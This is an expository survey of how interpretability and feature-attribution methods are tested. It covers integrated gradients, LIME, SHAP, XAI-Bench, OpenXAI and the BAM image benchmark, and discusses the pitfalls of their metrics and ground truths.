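# Benchmarks and debugging tests for interpretability methods

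## What it means to test an explanation method

An explanation method, also called an interpretability method, is a procedure for explaining either a single output of a trained machine-learning model or the model's inner workings. The most common kind is feature attribution, which gives each input feature (such as a table column, a pixel or a word) a number for its contribution to one output. Data scientists use attributions to check a loan model or a medical classifier before anyone relies on it. Safety researchers hope that explanations of a model's inner workings will expose dangerous behaviour that ordinary testing misses. Both uses depend on the explanation being correct, which researchers check with benchmarks and debugging tests.

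There is good reason to doubt explanation methods, because they contradict one another. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. 22 of them almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. One had seen a case where a past bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial under one method and against it under another. The team then trained a neural network on COMPAS, a dataset of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each, and compared six attribution methods in pairs. For 10 of the 15 pairs, the feature rankings were negatively correlated on multiple defendants. When the team asked practitioners how they chose between conflicting explanations, 86% of the answers were either an arbitrary rule, such as using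 a favourite method, or "don't know". Their choices couldn't be checked, because nobody knew how the network had actually used the seven features.

### The methods

A model maps an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ to an output $F(x)$. The simplest attribution is the gradient, $\partial F/\partial x_i$, which measures how fast the output changes as feature $i$ changes slightly. Gradient times input multiplies this by the feature's value, giving $x_i \cdot \partial F/\partial x_i$. For a linear model, this product is the feature's coefficient times its value, a quantity analysts have long inspected by hand.

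Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show where gradients go wrong with a network of one variable, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit for an output that depends on nothing else. Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ (a black image, say) to the input:

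$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is one half. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives $x$ an attribution of 1, the full change in the output. In general, the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no access to the model's internals. It switches random words or image patches off, records the model's output on each altered copy, and fits a simple model $g$ to the results:

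$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; L(F, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $L$ is the error of $g$, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. Usually $g$ is linear, and its few weights are the explanation. Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledge that no list of present and absent patches can explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", and that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is strongly nonlinear even near $x$.

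Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players. Here the features are the players. Each gets the average change in output when it joins the others, taken over all orders of joining:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are known. Few models accept inputs with missing features, so we have to define what "known" means. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines $v(S)$ for SHAP as the expected output given the values of the features in $S$. This is hard to compute, and the usual estimates assume that the features are independent, which is false for a table of ages and criminal records. The paper's Kernel SHAP makes the estimate with a regression like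 LIME's but with different weights.

Methods that work in similar ways can easily agree and both be wrong. In the image experiments of Krishna and colleagues, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which share their patches and their style of regression, ranked patches similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. By contrast, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 across pixels.

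Even a full view of the model would not always settle which explanation is right. An example from Sundararajan and colleagues is $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients gives $(1, 0)$ because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the line from baseline to input. Shapley values give $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ because whichever feature is added second raises the output from 0 to 1. Resetting each feature to zero in turn and recording the drop in output gives $(1, 1)$. All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things, so whoever builds a test has to choose what an explanation should measure before there can be a right answer.

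Other methods examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. In an ablation, a researcher replaces the activations of one part with a neutral value and observes how the output changes. In patching, the replacement comes from the same part's activations on a different input, which shows whether that part carries the difference between the two inputs. Researchers use these experiments to find circuits. A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one task. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of work on model internals by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls a circuit necessary if ablating it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when activations from a corrupted input replace all those outside the circuit. By the review's estimate, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in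 a behaviour.

Single neurons make poor units of analysis because many respond to several kinds of thing, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. One response is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, $h \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$, with nearly all the $z_j$ equal to zero. Researchers hope that each direction $d_j$ stands for one feature that a person can recognise. But the SAE only decomposes the activations. Somebody still has to describe the pieces and then test the descriptions, and Sharkey and colleagues treat these as separate steps.

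### Right about the data or right about the model

Ribeiro and colleagues describe a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the outcome that the model had to predict. If a model trained on this dataset relies on the ID, an attribution that ranks the ID highest describes the model correctly, even though it makes no medical sense.

An explanation can be tested against two standards. Data ground truth is the set of features that determine the label in the process that generated the data. Model ground truth is the set of features or internal parts that the model under test uses, whether or not it should. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) draw this distinction in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* and prefer model ground truth, as do most people who evaluate explanations. That seems right, because a method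 that always named the true causes of disease would be useless for finding the leaked ID.

A classifier can be accurate and still rely on words unrelated to its task. Ribeiro's team trained one to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanations highlighted words like "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

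Miró-Nicolau and colleagues obtain model ground truth by removing one component of the input, such as the wings from a drawing of a bird, and treating the change in the model's output as that component's true importance. This works even for a bad model, and one of their classifiers had an F1 score of only 0.63 (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect). The same procedure gave $(1,1)$ for the minimum function, so using it in a benchmark means choosing one definition of importance over another.

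The standard has to be stricter for circuits. Two networks can give the same output on every possible input but compute it in different ways. Sundararajan's team require an attribution method to treat such networks identically, which is sensible if the question is what the inputs contribute. A circuit method must tell them apart, because it is meant to show how a network computes its output. To test one, researchers need a model whose internal parts they know, not just its inputs and outputs.

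### Faithful or merely convincing

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

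The two authors argue that people cannot grade explanations for faithfulness, because graders who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Labels from human experts have the same defect, since they record what the model ought to use, which may differ from what it does use. A common test of image attributions measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box drawn around the object. But a classifier may recognise a cabbage butterfly partly from the leaf it sits on, and an accurate attribution would then score lower for including the leaf.

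Measuring whether people perform better with explanations than without them doesn't show whether the explanations are accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight would be false as an account of the model. This kind of usefulness is worth having, but it is different from accuracy. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) also distinguishes the two, calling them persuasibility and fidelity, and warns that pursuing user satisfaction can produce explanations that persuade people instead of interpreting the system.

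### What a low score can mean

Any benchmark has four parts: data, a model, an explanation method, and a metric that turns explanations into scores. A fault in any of the four can cause a poor score, though people tend to blame the method.

A popular test scrambles the pixels that an attribution ranks highest and measures how far the model's score for the image drops. A large drop is taken as evidence that the attribution is right, but the score may also drop simply because the scrambled image is unlike anything in the network's training data. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of separated artefacts of altering the data from errors by the model and errors by the attribution method, so they turned to axioms instead. Miró-Nicolau's team address the artefacts by training the model on drawings with parts already missing, so that an input without wings,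 for example, still resembles the training data.

A test can be misleading if the model does not learn what the benchmark's designers intended. If they label pictures by the object but the network uses the background to classify them, a faithful attribution will highlight the background and score worse against the data ground truth. High test accuracy makes this less likely but does not rule it out, as the newsgroup classifier shows.

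It is hard to tell whether a test result reflects the idea behind an explanation method or the settings used to run it. On one set of time series, Kernel SHAP scored 0.007 for similarity to the true importances, where 1 is perfect. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues had run it with each time step as a separate feature, in series of up to 1,251 steps, and with a reduced set of reference data to save computation. A variant of SHAP that scores whole windows of time reached 0.424 on the same series, so it would be rash to conclude from the lower score that Shapley values themselves are at fault.

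Changing the metric alone can reverse a ranking. On bird silhouettes, the same researchers found that integrated gradients tied for first place by similarity, with 0.380, and LIME came last with 0.293. On a second metric, which measured how well the attributions separate important pixels from randomly chosen ones, LIME led with 0.932 and integrated gradients scored 0.510, about what a random map would get. LIME had worked on patches that already separated bird from background, and the second metric mostly measures that separation.

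The choice of ground truth can affect the scores just as much. In the tabular experiment, the plain gradient scored 0.980, far ahead of integrated gradients (0.642), Kernel SHAP (0.601) and LIME (0.560). But the experiment defined a feature's true importance as the change in output when its value dropped by one step in a hundred, which is very nearly the definition of a gradient. The result therefore gives a data scientist little guidance on which method to prefer.

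### Known answers and realistic models

The surest way to know what a model does is to build it by hand. A person who sets every weight knows which features matter and what each part does. But such networks are small, and training may never produce anything like them. Hand-written rules can replace the network and give the same certainty, but they have no activations to patch, so they suit only methods that need just inputs and outputs.

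A network trained on synthetic data is a step closer to practice. Researchers know the rule behind the labels, but they must check that the network learned this rule and not a shortcut. Model organisms are closer still. These are models trained to have a known behaviour, such as language models with a planted decision rule. Researchers can confirm the behaviour by experiment, but they may not know which parts of the network produce it or whether it resembles behaviour that arises unplanned. Ordinary trained models are fully realistic, but researchers do not know the correct explanation of their behaviour, so they rely on proxy metrics such as the pixel-scrambling test.

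Miró-Nicolau and colleagues offer synthetic tests as a complement to evaluation in real applications. If a method wrongly explains a simple network with a known answer, that failure needs to be accounted for before anyone applies the method to a large network. Success on the simple network, however, does not establish that the method will work on the large one.

### Ranking methods and catching faults

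A benchmark usually runs several methods over many cases and ranks them by average score, which can hide how much a method's results vary between cases. For example, integrated gradients averaged 0.380 on the silhouettes, with a standard deviation of 0.430, so its scores must have varied widely from one image to the next.

A debugging test is narrower. It sets up one case with a known fault or a known answer and checks whether a given method visibly gets it wrong. The flat network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ is a small example, and the plain gradient fails it. A debugging test doesn't rank methods, and passing it rules out only the one failure being tested.

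Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such evidence is lopsided, because one clear counter-example disproves the claim that a method is always faithful, while proving it would mean checking nearly every possible input. They consider the steady supply of counter-examples unproductive. Any explanation simplifies the model and so must depart from it somewhere, and they would rather ask how faithful a method is, on which tasks and for which inputs. Their objection is fair for contrived cases but weaker when the planted fault is one that people meet in practice, such as a classifier that depends on a leaked ID number, because people wanted the method in order to find that kind of fault.

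### How far standards exist

As of 2026, there is still little agreement on how to test explanation methods. According to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, a systematic review by Dembinsky and colleagues counted more than 400 metrics for explanations in 41 families. Several studies have tested such metrics and found many of the popular ones unreliable and unstable across experimental settings. For language models, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

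Evaluation is no better in research on model internals. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers score SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations and circuits by how well they recover behaviour, although people use both to steer models. They also find hand-picked examples, unreported failures and missing comparisons with simple baselines such as random activations. They recommend reporting five things for every method: whether its scores match the effects of real interventions, how much of the behaviour it accounts for, whether the findings survive a change of random seed or wording, whether the parts it identifies are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour, and whether people can use the result. They present this as a starting point, and concede that the full set may be too demanding for large studies and that the thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis.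 They also make a less demanding recommendation, that anyone who claims a circuit matters should ablate random parts of the same size and report what happens.

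## XAI-Bench and OpenXAI: synthetic tables with known distributions

Shapley values rest on $v(S)$, a model's expected output when we know only the features in $S$. We can't compute it exactly from a table of real data. A table of wines with 11 measurements, for example, has 2,048 subsets of features, and for most of them no other wine shares the values of the wine being explained, so there is nothing to average over. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, which introduced XAI-Bench. They generate every row of the benchmark from a probability distribution they chose, so they can calculate the distribution of the remaining features given any subset.

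### How XAI-Bench builds a table

A standard XAI-Bench table has five features that follow a multivariate normal distribution. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, which the experimenter sets. Liu's team produce each label by applying a chosen function to each feature and adding the results. In the linear version, the weights are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the nonlinear additive version, the label is $\sin x_1 + |x_2| + x_3^2 + e^{x_4}$, so the fifth feature again has no effect. A third version uses step functions, and a fourth uses weights that reverse their order when the features sum to a negative number. The team rescale the labels, train a model (linear regression, a decision tree or a small neural network) on 1,000 rows, and explain its outputs on another 100.

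The normal distribution is convenient because it stays normal when some of its features are fixed. If we know the features in group $B$, the remaining group $A$ has mean and covariance

$$\mu_{A|B} = \mu_A + \Sigma_{AB}\Sigma_{BB}^{-1}(x_B - \mu_B), \qquad \Sigma_{A|B} = \Sigma_{AA} - \Sigma_{AB}\Sigma_{BB}^{-1}\Sigma_{BA}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the table of covariances. (The paper prints a plus sign in the second formula, evidently a slip, since knowing one feature cannot make us less certain about another.) With two features this is simple: given $x_2$, the other feature has mean $\rho x_2$ and variance $1-\rho^2$. To find $v(S)$, the experimenter draws many rows from this distribution, runs the model on each and averages the outputs. The average can be as precise as computing time allows.

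### The five scores

XAI-Bench has five metrics, and all of them compare an explanation's weights $w_1, \dots, w_D$ with the trained model $f$. The one called faithfulness is narrower than the general property of that name. It takes away one feature at a time, fills the gap with what the other features imply, and correlates the resulting change in output with the weights:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \operatorname{corr}_{i}\Big(\big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x') \mid x'_j = x_j \text{ for all } j \neq i] - f(x)\,\big|,\; w_i\Big)$$

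As printed, the formula takes the absolute value of the change but keeps the sign of the weight, so it lowers the score of an explanation that correctly gives a feature a large negative weight.

Monotonicity adds features instead, starting from none and taking the highest-weighted first. Let $S_i$ be the top $i$ features and $\delta_i = v(S_{i+1}) - v(S_i)$ the change from adding the next one. If the ranking is right, the early changes should be the largest, and the score is the share of neighbouring pairs for which this holds:

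$$\text{monotonicity} = \frac{1}{D-1}\sum_{i=0}^{D-2} \mathbb{1}\big[\,|\delta_i| \ge |\delta_{i+1}|\,\big]$$

This follows the paper's verbal description. The printed formula reverses the inequality, which would turn a score of $s$ into roughly $1-s$ and rank the best method last. With five features, there are only four comparisons per row, and a random order gets about half of them right.

Two further metrics are ROAR, which trains a new model after removing the top-ranked features, and the correlation between the weights and the true Shapley values. Computing the true Shapley values requires all $2^D$ subsets of the $D$ features, so the second metric is practical only for tables with few features.

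Infidelity is an error, so lower is better. It treats the weights as slopes, uses them to predict how the output will respond to a random change $\varepsilon$ in the input, and averages the squared mistake:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\Big[\big(w \cdot \varepsilon - \big(f(x) - f(x-\varepsilon)\big)\big)^2\Big]$$

*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the kind of fault that infidelity catches. The paper concerns networks that produce their own explanatory weights along with each prediction. Suppose that $f(x) = x_1 + 3x_2$ and the input is $(2,4)$, so the output is 14. The weights $(7, 0)$ also give 14 when multiplied by the input, but they are false, because raising $x_1$ by 1 raises the output by 1, not 7. If $\varepsilon$ is independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$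 on each feature, the infidelity is $45\sigma^2$ for these weights and zero for the true slopes $(1,3)$.

Correct Shapley values do even worse than the false weights. If the features are independent with mean 0, the Shapley values here are $(2, 12)$, and their infidelity is $82\sigma^2$. Shapley values are contributions to the output, not slopes, so a tester has to know to divide them by the feature values to recover $(1,3)$. The last two metrics therefore have different right answers even for a linear model, and a method's raw output can be perfect on both only by coincidence.

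### Two meanings of "removing" a feature

Correlated features raise a harder problem. For example, suppose a model returns its first feature, $f(x) = x_1$, on a table where the two features have mean 0 and correlation 0.8, and we want to explain its output at $(1,1)$.

The expected output is 0 when neither feature is known, 1 when $x_1$ is known, and 0.8 when only $x_2 = 1$ is known, because $x_1$ averages 0.8 among rows with $x_2 = 1$. Adding $x_1$ first therefore raises the expectation by 1, and adding it second raises it by 0.2, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.6. Feature $x_2$ gets the remaining 0.4, although the model never uses it.

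These are observational expectations, because they use the information one feature gives about another. Interventional expectations treat the known and unknown features as independent. Learning $x_2$ then gives no information about $x_1$, so the expected output stays at 0 and the Shapley values are $(1, 0)$. The correct explanation is therefore $(1, 0)$ by the interventional standard and $(0.6, 0.4)$ by the observational one.

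XAI-Bench supports both interventional and observational expectations. Liu and colleagues recommend interventional expectations for explaining why a model refused a loan, and observational ones for finding which genes drive a response to a drug. The choice seems clear for the loan, because an applicant who learns from an observational explanation that $x_2$ counted for 0.4 might go to some trouble to change it, and the model's answer would stay the same.

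However, the paper's formulas define the five metrics with observational expectations. The usual SHAP software assumes independent features, so its target is $(1,0)$. On a table with correlated features, part of its error on the Shapley metric comes from this difference in targets.

### The scores of 2021

Liu and colleagues compared SHAP and LIME with four less common methods and with random weights. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that estimates the dependence between features. MAPLE selects both nearby rows and relevant features. L2X picks a small set of informative features, and breakDown greedily picks the features with the greatest effect on the output. The table shows the averages for a neural network on nonlinear additive data with $\rho = 0.5$.

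| Method | Faithfulness | Monotonicity | ROAR | Correlation with true Shapley values | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.002 | 0.525 | 0.380 | 0.004 | 0.114 |
| SHAP | 0.651 | 0.537 | 0.455 | 0.810 | 0.050 |
| SHAPR | 0.799 | 0.550 | 0.465 | 0.930 | 0.036 |
| LIME | 0.524 | 0.517 | 0.432 | 0.711 | 0.053 |
| MAPLE | 0.478 | 0.543 | 0.432 | 0.530 | 0.019 |
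| L2X | 0.000 | 0.535 | 0.365 | −0.014 | 0.025 |
| breakDown | 0.110 | 0.562 | 0.329 | −0.127 | 0.126 |

The strangest result is in the last row, where BreakDown has the worst correlation with the true Shapley values but the best monotonicity. Liu and colleagues explain that its greedy procedure closely resembles the way monotonicity adds features. They may be right, but the monotonicity scores hardly distinguish the methods. All seven scores lie between 0.517 and 0.562, with standard deviations around 0.02, and LIME scores below random weights. Without the random control, a reader might have mistaken 0.562 for a modest success.

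L2X does no better than random weights on faithfulness or the Shapley metric, yet it has the second-best infidelity score. This is probably because the team rescaled its weights to add up to 1, which keeps them small, and small weights cannot make large errors in predicting small changes. The team also trained L2X on 1,000 examples, where its inventors had used a million, and acknowledges that it often failed, so its results are weak evidence about the method as designed.

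Most methods scored worse as the correlation between features increased. On linear data with independent features, most had a faithfulness above 0.9, but LIME's score fell by as much as 90% as $\rho$ approached 0.99. The metric also changes with $\rho$. In the model that returns $x_1$, removing $x_1$ at the input $(1,1)$ changes the expected output by $1-\rho$, which is 1 for independent features, 0.2 at a correlation of 0.8 and only 0.01 at 0.99. When every feature is nearly a copy of the others, removing one has almost no effect by this measure, and the remaining differences depend on small quirks of each row. The published curves don't show whether a score fell because the explanation got worse or because the removal effects used as the reference nearly vanished.

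### A rerun in 2026

Hammer and colleagues reran XAI-Bench in 2026 with a newer type of network for tables. On linear data, LIME and SHAP had correlations of 0.89 and 0.88 with the true Shapley values. On nonlinear data, the correlations were 0.13 and 0.09, compared with 0.07 for random weights. In 2021, the two methods had reached 0.711 and 0.810 on nonlinear data.

Hammer's team do not discuss the gap. The network is different, and the metrics seem to be too. On linear data, random weights scored 0.58 for faithfulness in the team's tests, compared with almost exactly 0 in 2021. Some of the team's retraining-based faithfulness scores also exceed 1, which is impossible for a correlation. An XAI-Bench score evidently depends on the model and the code as well as the explanation method, so scores from separate papers should not go into one ranking.

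In the rerun, random weights had the best score on the monotonicity version of ROAR for two of the three types of data. Hammer and colleagues prefer infidelity divided by the variance of the random changes, and their method does very well on it. But their training penalty pushes the network's weights to predict its outputs at nearby points, which is close to what infidelity measures. On the nonlinear data, their method's correlation with the true Shapley values was −0.04.

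### Imitating a real table

A table of five equally correlated features doesn't look much like real data, so Liu's team also built a synthetic version of the wine dataset, which has 4,898 wines, 11 features and a quality rating from 0 to 10. They generated normally distributed features with the same covariances as the real ones, then rated each synthetic wine based on the real wines most similar to it.

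One of their two checks on the result was the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely separate ones. It averaged 0.20 across the features, taken one at a time, and was 0.23 for the ratings. The team call this a good fit, which seems generous. A normal distribution reproduces the straight-line relationships between real features but not the curved ones, and comparing single columns can't show whether those relationships are missing.

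For the other check, they trained models on the real and the simulated wines and compared the explanations on the same real test wines. For SHAP, LIME and MAPLE, the mean squared difference was between 0.009 and 0.052, against 1.988 for random explanations. This gap is less impressive than it looks, because two independent draws from a standard normal distribution have an expected squared difference of 2 whatever the data, and small attributions cannot differ by much. L2X had the smallest differences, below 0.001.

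On the simulated wine data, with a decision tree as the model, the best method depended on the metric. SHAPR again came closest to the true Shapley values, with a score of 0.945, but it had the lowest ROAR score of any method, 0.549, compared with 0.698 for random weights. MAPLE had the highest ROAR score, 0.818, but a faithfulness score of only 0.034.

Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024), in *BEExAI*, object that synthetic data may not represent real situations, so they benchmark explanation methods on about 50 real datasets, whose distributions are unknown. They replace removed features with zero and acknowledge that the altered rows may not resemble the data. Liu's team had chosen known distributions over real data. They recommend XAI-Bench only for developing methods before trials with people, which they consider the one foolproof test. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, though, such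 trials measure usefulness, not accuracy.

### Does the model follow the planted rule?

In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) raised a different objection to synthetic tables. If the labels depend on features A and B, which correlate with C and D, a model could rely on C and D and still be very accurate. An explanation that named C and D would then be faithful to the model but wrong by the labelling rule. Agarwal and colleagues borrowed this argument from work by Faber and colleagues on graph networks and directed it at XAI-Bench in particular.

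This warning is sound in general but doesn't quite fit XAI-Bench, whose five metrics use the trained model's outputs, not the labelling rule. If the network relied on C, its outputs would follow C. The data still affect the metrics through the observational expectations, which let A stand in for a missing C and so give A some of the credit. Interventional expectations would remove most of this problem.

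OpenXAI's own generator avoids correlated features. It places rows in well-separated clusters, each centred six units out along one axis, and features are independent within each cluster. Each cluster has its own rule, in which a random mask selects each feature with probability one in four and random weights between −1 and 1 set how much the selected features count. The mask gives the correct set of important features for every row in the cluster. The table supplied with the benchmark has 5,000 rows and 20 features.

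Agarwal and colleagues claim that any accurate model trained on such a table will adhere to the planted rules, but their theorem covers only the most accurate model. They argue by contradiction that if this model used the wrong features in some cluster, a model with the right features would be more accurate. The proof does not establish whether a less accurate model follows the rules. The neural network they supply classifies 90.32% of the test rows correctly, and some of its errors could come from using the wrong features. Their logistic regression reaches 81.76% but cannot follow the rules, because it has a single coefficient per feature and the rules differ from cluster to cluster.

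The theorem also doesn't account for how a model distinguishes the clusters. Suppose feature 3 is near 6 in one cluster and near 0 everywhere else, and this cluster's mask excludes it. A network that applies the right rule must still use feature 3 to select that rule. Small changes to the feature would not change the output, but setting it to zero could make the network apply another cluster's rule. An attribution method that credits feature 3 would be wrong according to the mask, even though it arguably describes the network correctly.

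OpenXAI's default table uses independent features, which makes the correct answer clearer but leaves out the hardest case, correlated features. These are common in real tables, and they are where SHAP and SHAPR differ and where LIME's XAI-Bench scores fell sharply.

### OpenXAI on real data

OpenXAI also includes seven real datasets on credit, income, criminal justice and health, ranging from 768 to 102,209 rows. For each, it supplies a trained logistic regression, a trained neural network and public leaderboards. Six of its eleven metrics, such as the share of top features in common and the correlation between two rankings, measure agreement with a known answer. These six come from Krishna and colleagues, who had used them to measure disagreement between methods.

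OpenXAI's reported results use the coefficients of the logistic regression as the known answer. These describe the model, which meets the objection about planted rules, but they also determine which methods score well. In a logistic regression with output $p$ and coefficients $\beta_i$, the gradient for feature $i$ is $p(1-p)\beta_i$, so the gradients are always proportional to the coefficients. On a dataset of 9,871 applications for home-equity credit, the plain gradient scored 1.000 on all six metrics, as expected. SHAP's rank correlation with the coefficients was 0.291, the same as for gradient times input. Both methods multiply a coefficient by something that depends on the applicant's own values. If the applicant is average on a feature with a large coefficient, that feature contributes little to the decision, so ranking it low is not a mistake.

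Integrated gradients also scored 1.000, but only because OpenXAI ran it without the final multiplication by the distance from the baseline, so it returned the average gradient along the path. With that multiplication and a baseline of zero, it would rank the features of a logistic regression exactly as gradient times input does.

Two metrics need no known answer. One adds a little random noise to the top-ranked features and measures how far the prediction moves, and the other does the same to the remaining features. On the home-equity data, the logistic regression's prediction moved by 0.076 for the gradient's top features, 0.045 for SHAP's and 0.039 for randomly chosen ones. Equal noise on every feature moves a logistic regression most where the coefficients are largest, so this test largely repeats the comparison with the coefficients. The neural networks provide a more independent test,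 and the gap between the gradient and SHAP was narrower there, with corresponding figures of 0.074, 0.056 and 0.034 on a diabetes dataset.

The last three metrics measure stability, or how little an explanation changes when the input, the output or the network's internal activations change slightly. Integrated gradients was the most stable method on the logistic regressions, while LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad were nearly as unstable as random weights. Users may reasonably want stability, but it isn't evidence of correctness, because a method that returned the same list for every model and input would be perfectly stable. Agarwal's team also compared scores between groups, such as men and women, and found gaps for some methods, most notably SHAP and gradient times input on the income data.

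### Measuring the model directly

The synthetic framework that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues published in 2026 drops the assumption that a model follows its planted rule. For tables, they give each of three features a value from 0 to 1 in steps of a hundredth, and label a row positive if

$$0.5\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\big) + 0.25\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\big) + 0.125\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\big) > 0.6$$

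They train a network on about four million rows. They then calculate each row's true importances without using the rule, from the effect of lowering each feature by one step. The altered row is still valid, and since only about a million different rows exist, most of them probably appeared in the training data, which addresses the concern about unfamiliar inputs.

Such a small step favours the plain gradient, which ranked first. LORE, a rule-based method, came second with a similarity of 0.784. This choice of ground truth misses the effect of larger changes. For example, the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ is flat at $x = 2$, so lowering $x$ by a hundredth changes nothing and the true importance would be zero. The plain gradient would then score perfectly on the case that Sundararajan and colleagues devised to show its failure. A larger step, such as lowering $x$ to zero, would give $x$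 full credit. Measuring the trained model settles whether it follows the planted rule, but someone still has to choose the size of the change.

### A feature that matters but predicts nothing

In the model that returned $x_1$, the other feature was useless to the model and yet correlated with its output. The reverse can also happen. Suppose that $x_1$ is the weight of a full box, $x_2$ the weight of the box when empty, and the label $y$ the weight of the contents. Write $z$ for the contents and $d$ for the box, both measured from their averages, independent and with variance 1. Then

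$$y = z, \qquad x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = y$$

The model is perfect, but $x_2$ alone gives no information about $y$, because heavy boxes hold no more and no less than light ones. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable because it is useful only for cancelling noise in another feature. Is an explanation wrong to give $x_2$ credit?

Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and their colleagues hold that an important feature should have some statistical association with the label, and that people who read attributions usually assume it does. A doctor who sees a large negative weight on a blood measurement may conclude that patients with low values are more likely to be ill. That conclusion is false if the measurement only corrects for noise in another test.

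The argument for giving $x_2$ credit is that the model depends on it. If the scale for empty boxes breaks and always reports the average, the model outputs $z + d$, and its mean squared error rises from 0 to 1, no better than guessing the average contents every time. Someone who maintains the system needs to know about this dependence, and an explanation that gave $x_2$ no credit would hide it.

Switching between the two kinds of expectation does not resolve the dispute. If the contents are 1 unit above average and the box is 2 units above average, the input is $(3,2)$ and the output is 1. The interventional Shapley values are $(3, -2)$. In the observational case, the expected output is 1.5 given only $x_1 = 3$ and 0 given only $x_2$, so the Shapley values are $(1.25, -0.25)$. The credit to $x_2$ shrinks but does not disappear, because $x_2$ is informative once we know $x_1$.

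The credit is therefore correct by the standard of model ground truth, and the mistake is to read it as a claim about boxes and their contents. A benchmark that penalises this credit tests whether attributions can pick out the features associated with a label. Medical researchers looking for signs of a disease may well want that, but for a single feature they could check the association directly in the data, without explaining a model.

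## BAM and ROAR: pasted objects and removed pixels in photographs

A photograph prepared for an image classifier has about 50,000 pixels and comes from an unknown probability distribution, so researchers can't calculate the expectations that XAI-Bench calculates for tables. They have altered the photographs instead. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects into scenes so that they would know which parts mattered more to one model than to another. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) removed the pixels that each attribution method ranked highest and measured how much accuracy fell.

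### BAM: the same picture, two models

Yang and Kim built the BAM benchmark by cutting objects such as dogs and backpacks out of one photo collection and pasting them into scenes from another, such as bedrooms, corn fields and bamboo forests. Each object is a third to half the size of the scene and appears in a random position. The benchmark has 1,000 pictures for every combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, so knowing the object doesn't help predict the scene. They trained two copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on these pictures, one to name the object and the other to name the scene.

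They then checked that the two models relied on different things. The object model classified 91.1% of test pictures correctly, and 93.1% when plain grey replaced the scene. Without the object, its accuracy fell to 9.7%, about what guessing would give. The scene model scored 94.0% on the full pictures, 95.5% without the objects and 9.8% without the scenes. A dog's pixels, for example, clearly matter more to the object model than to the scene model. These results don't show exactly how much the pixels matter to either model, but BAM relies only on comparisons between the two.

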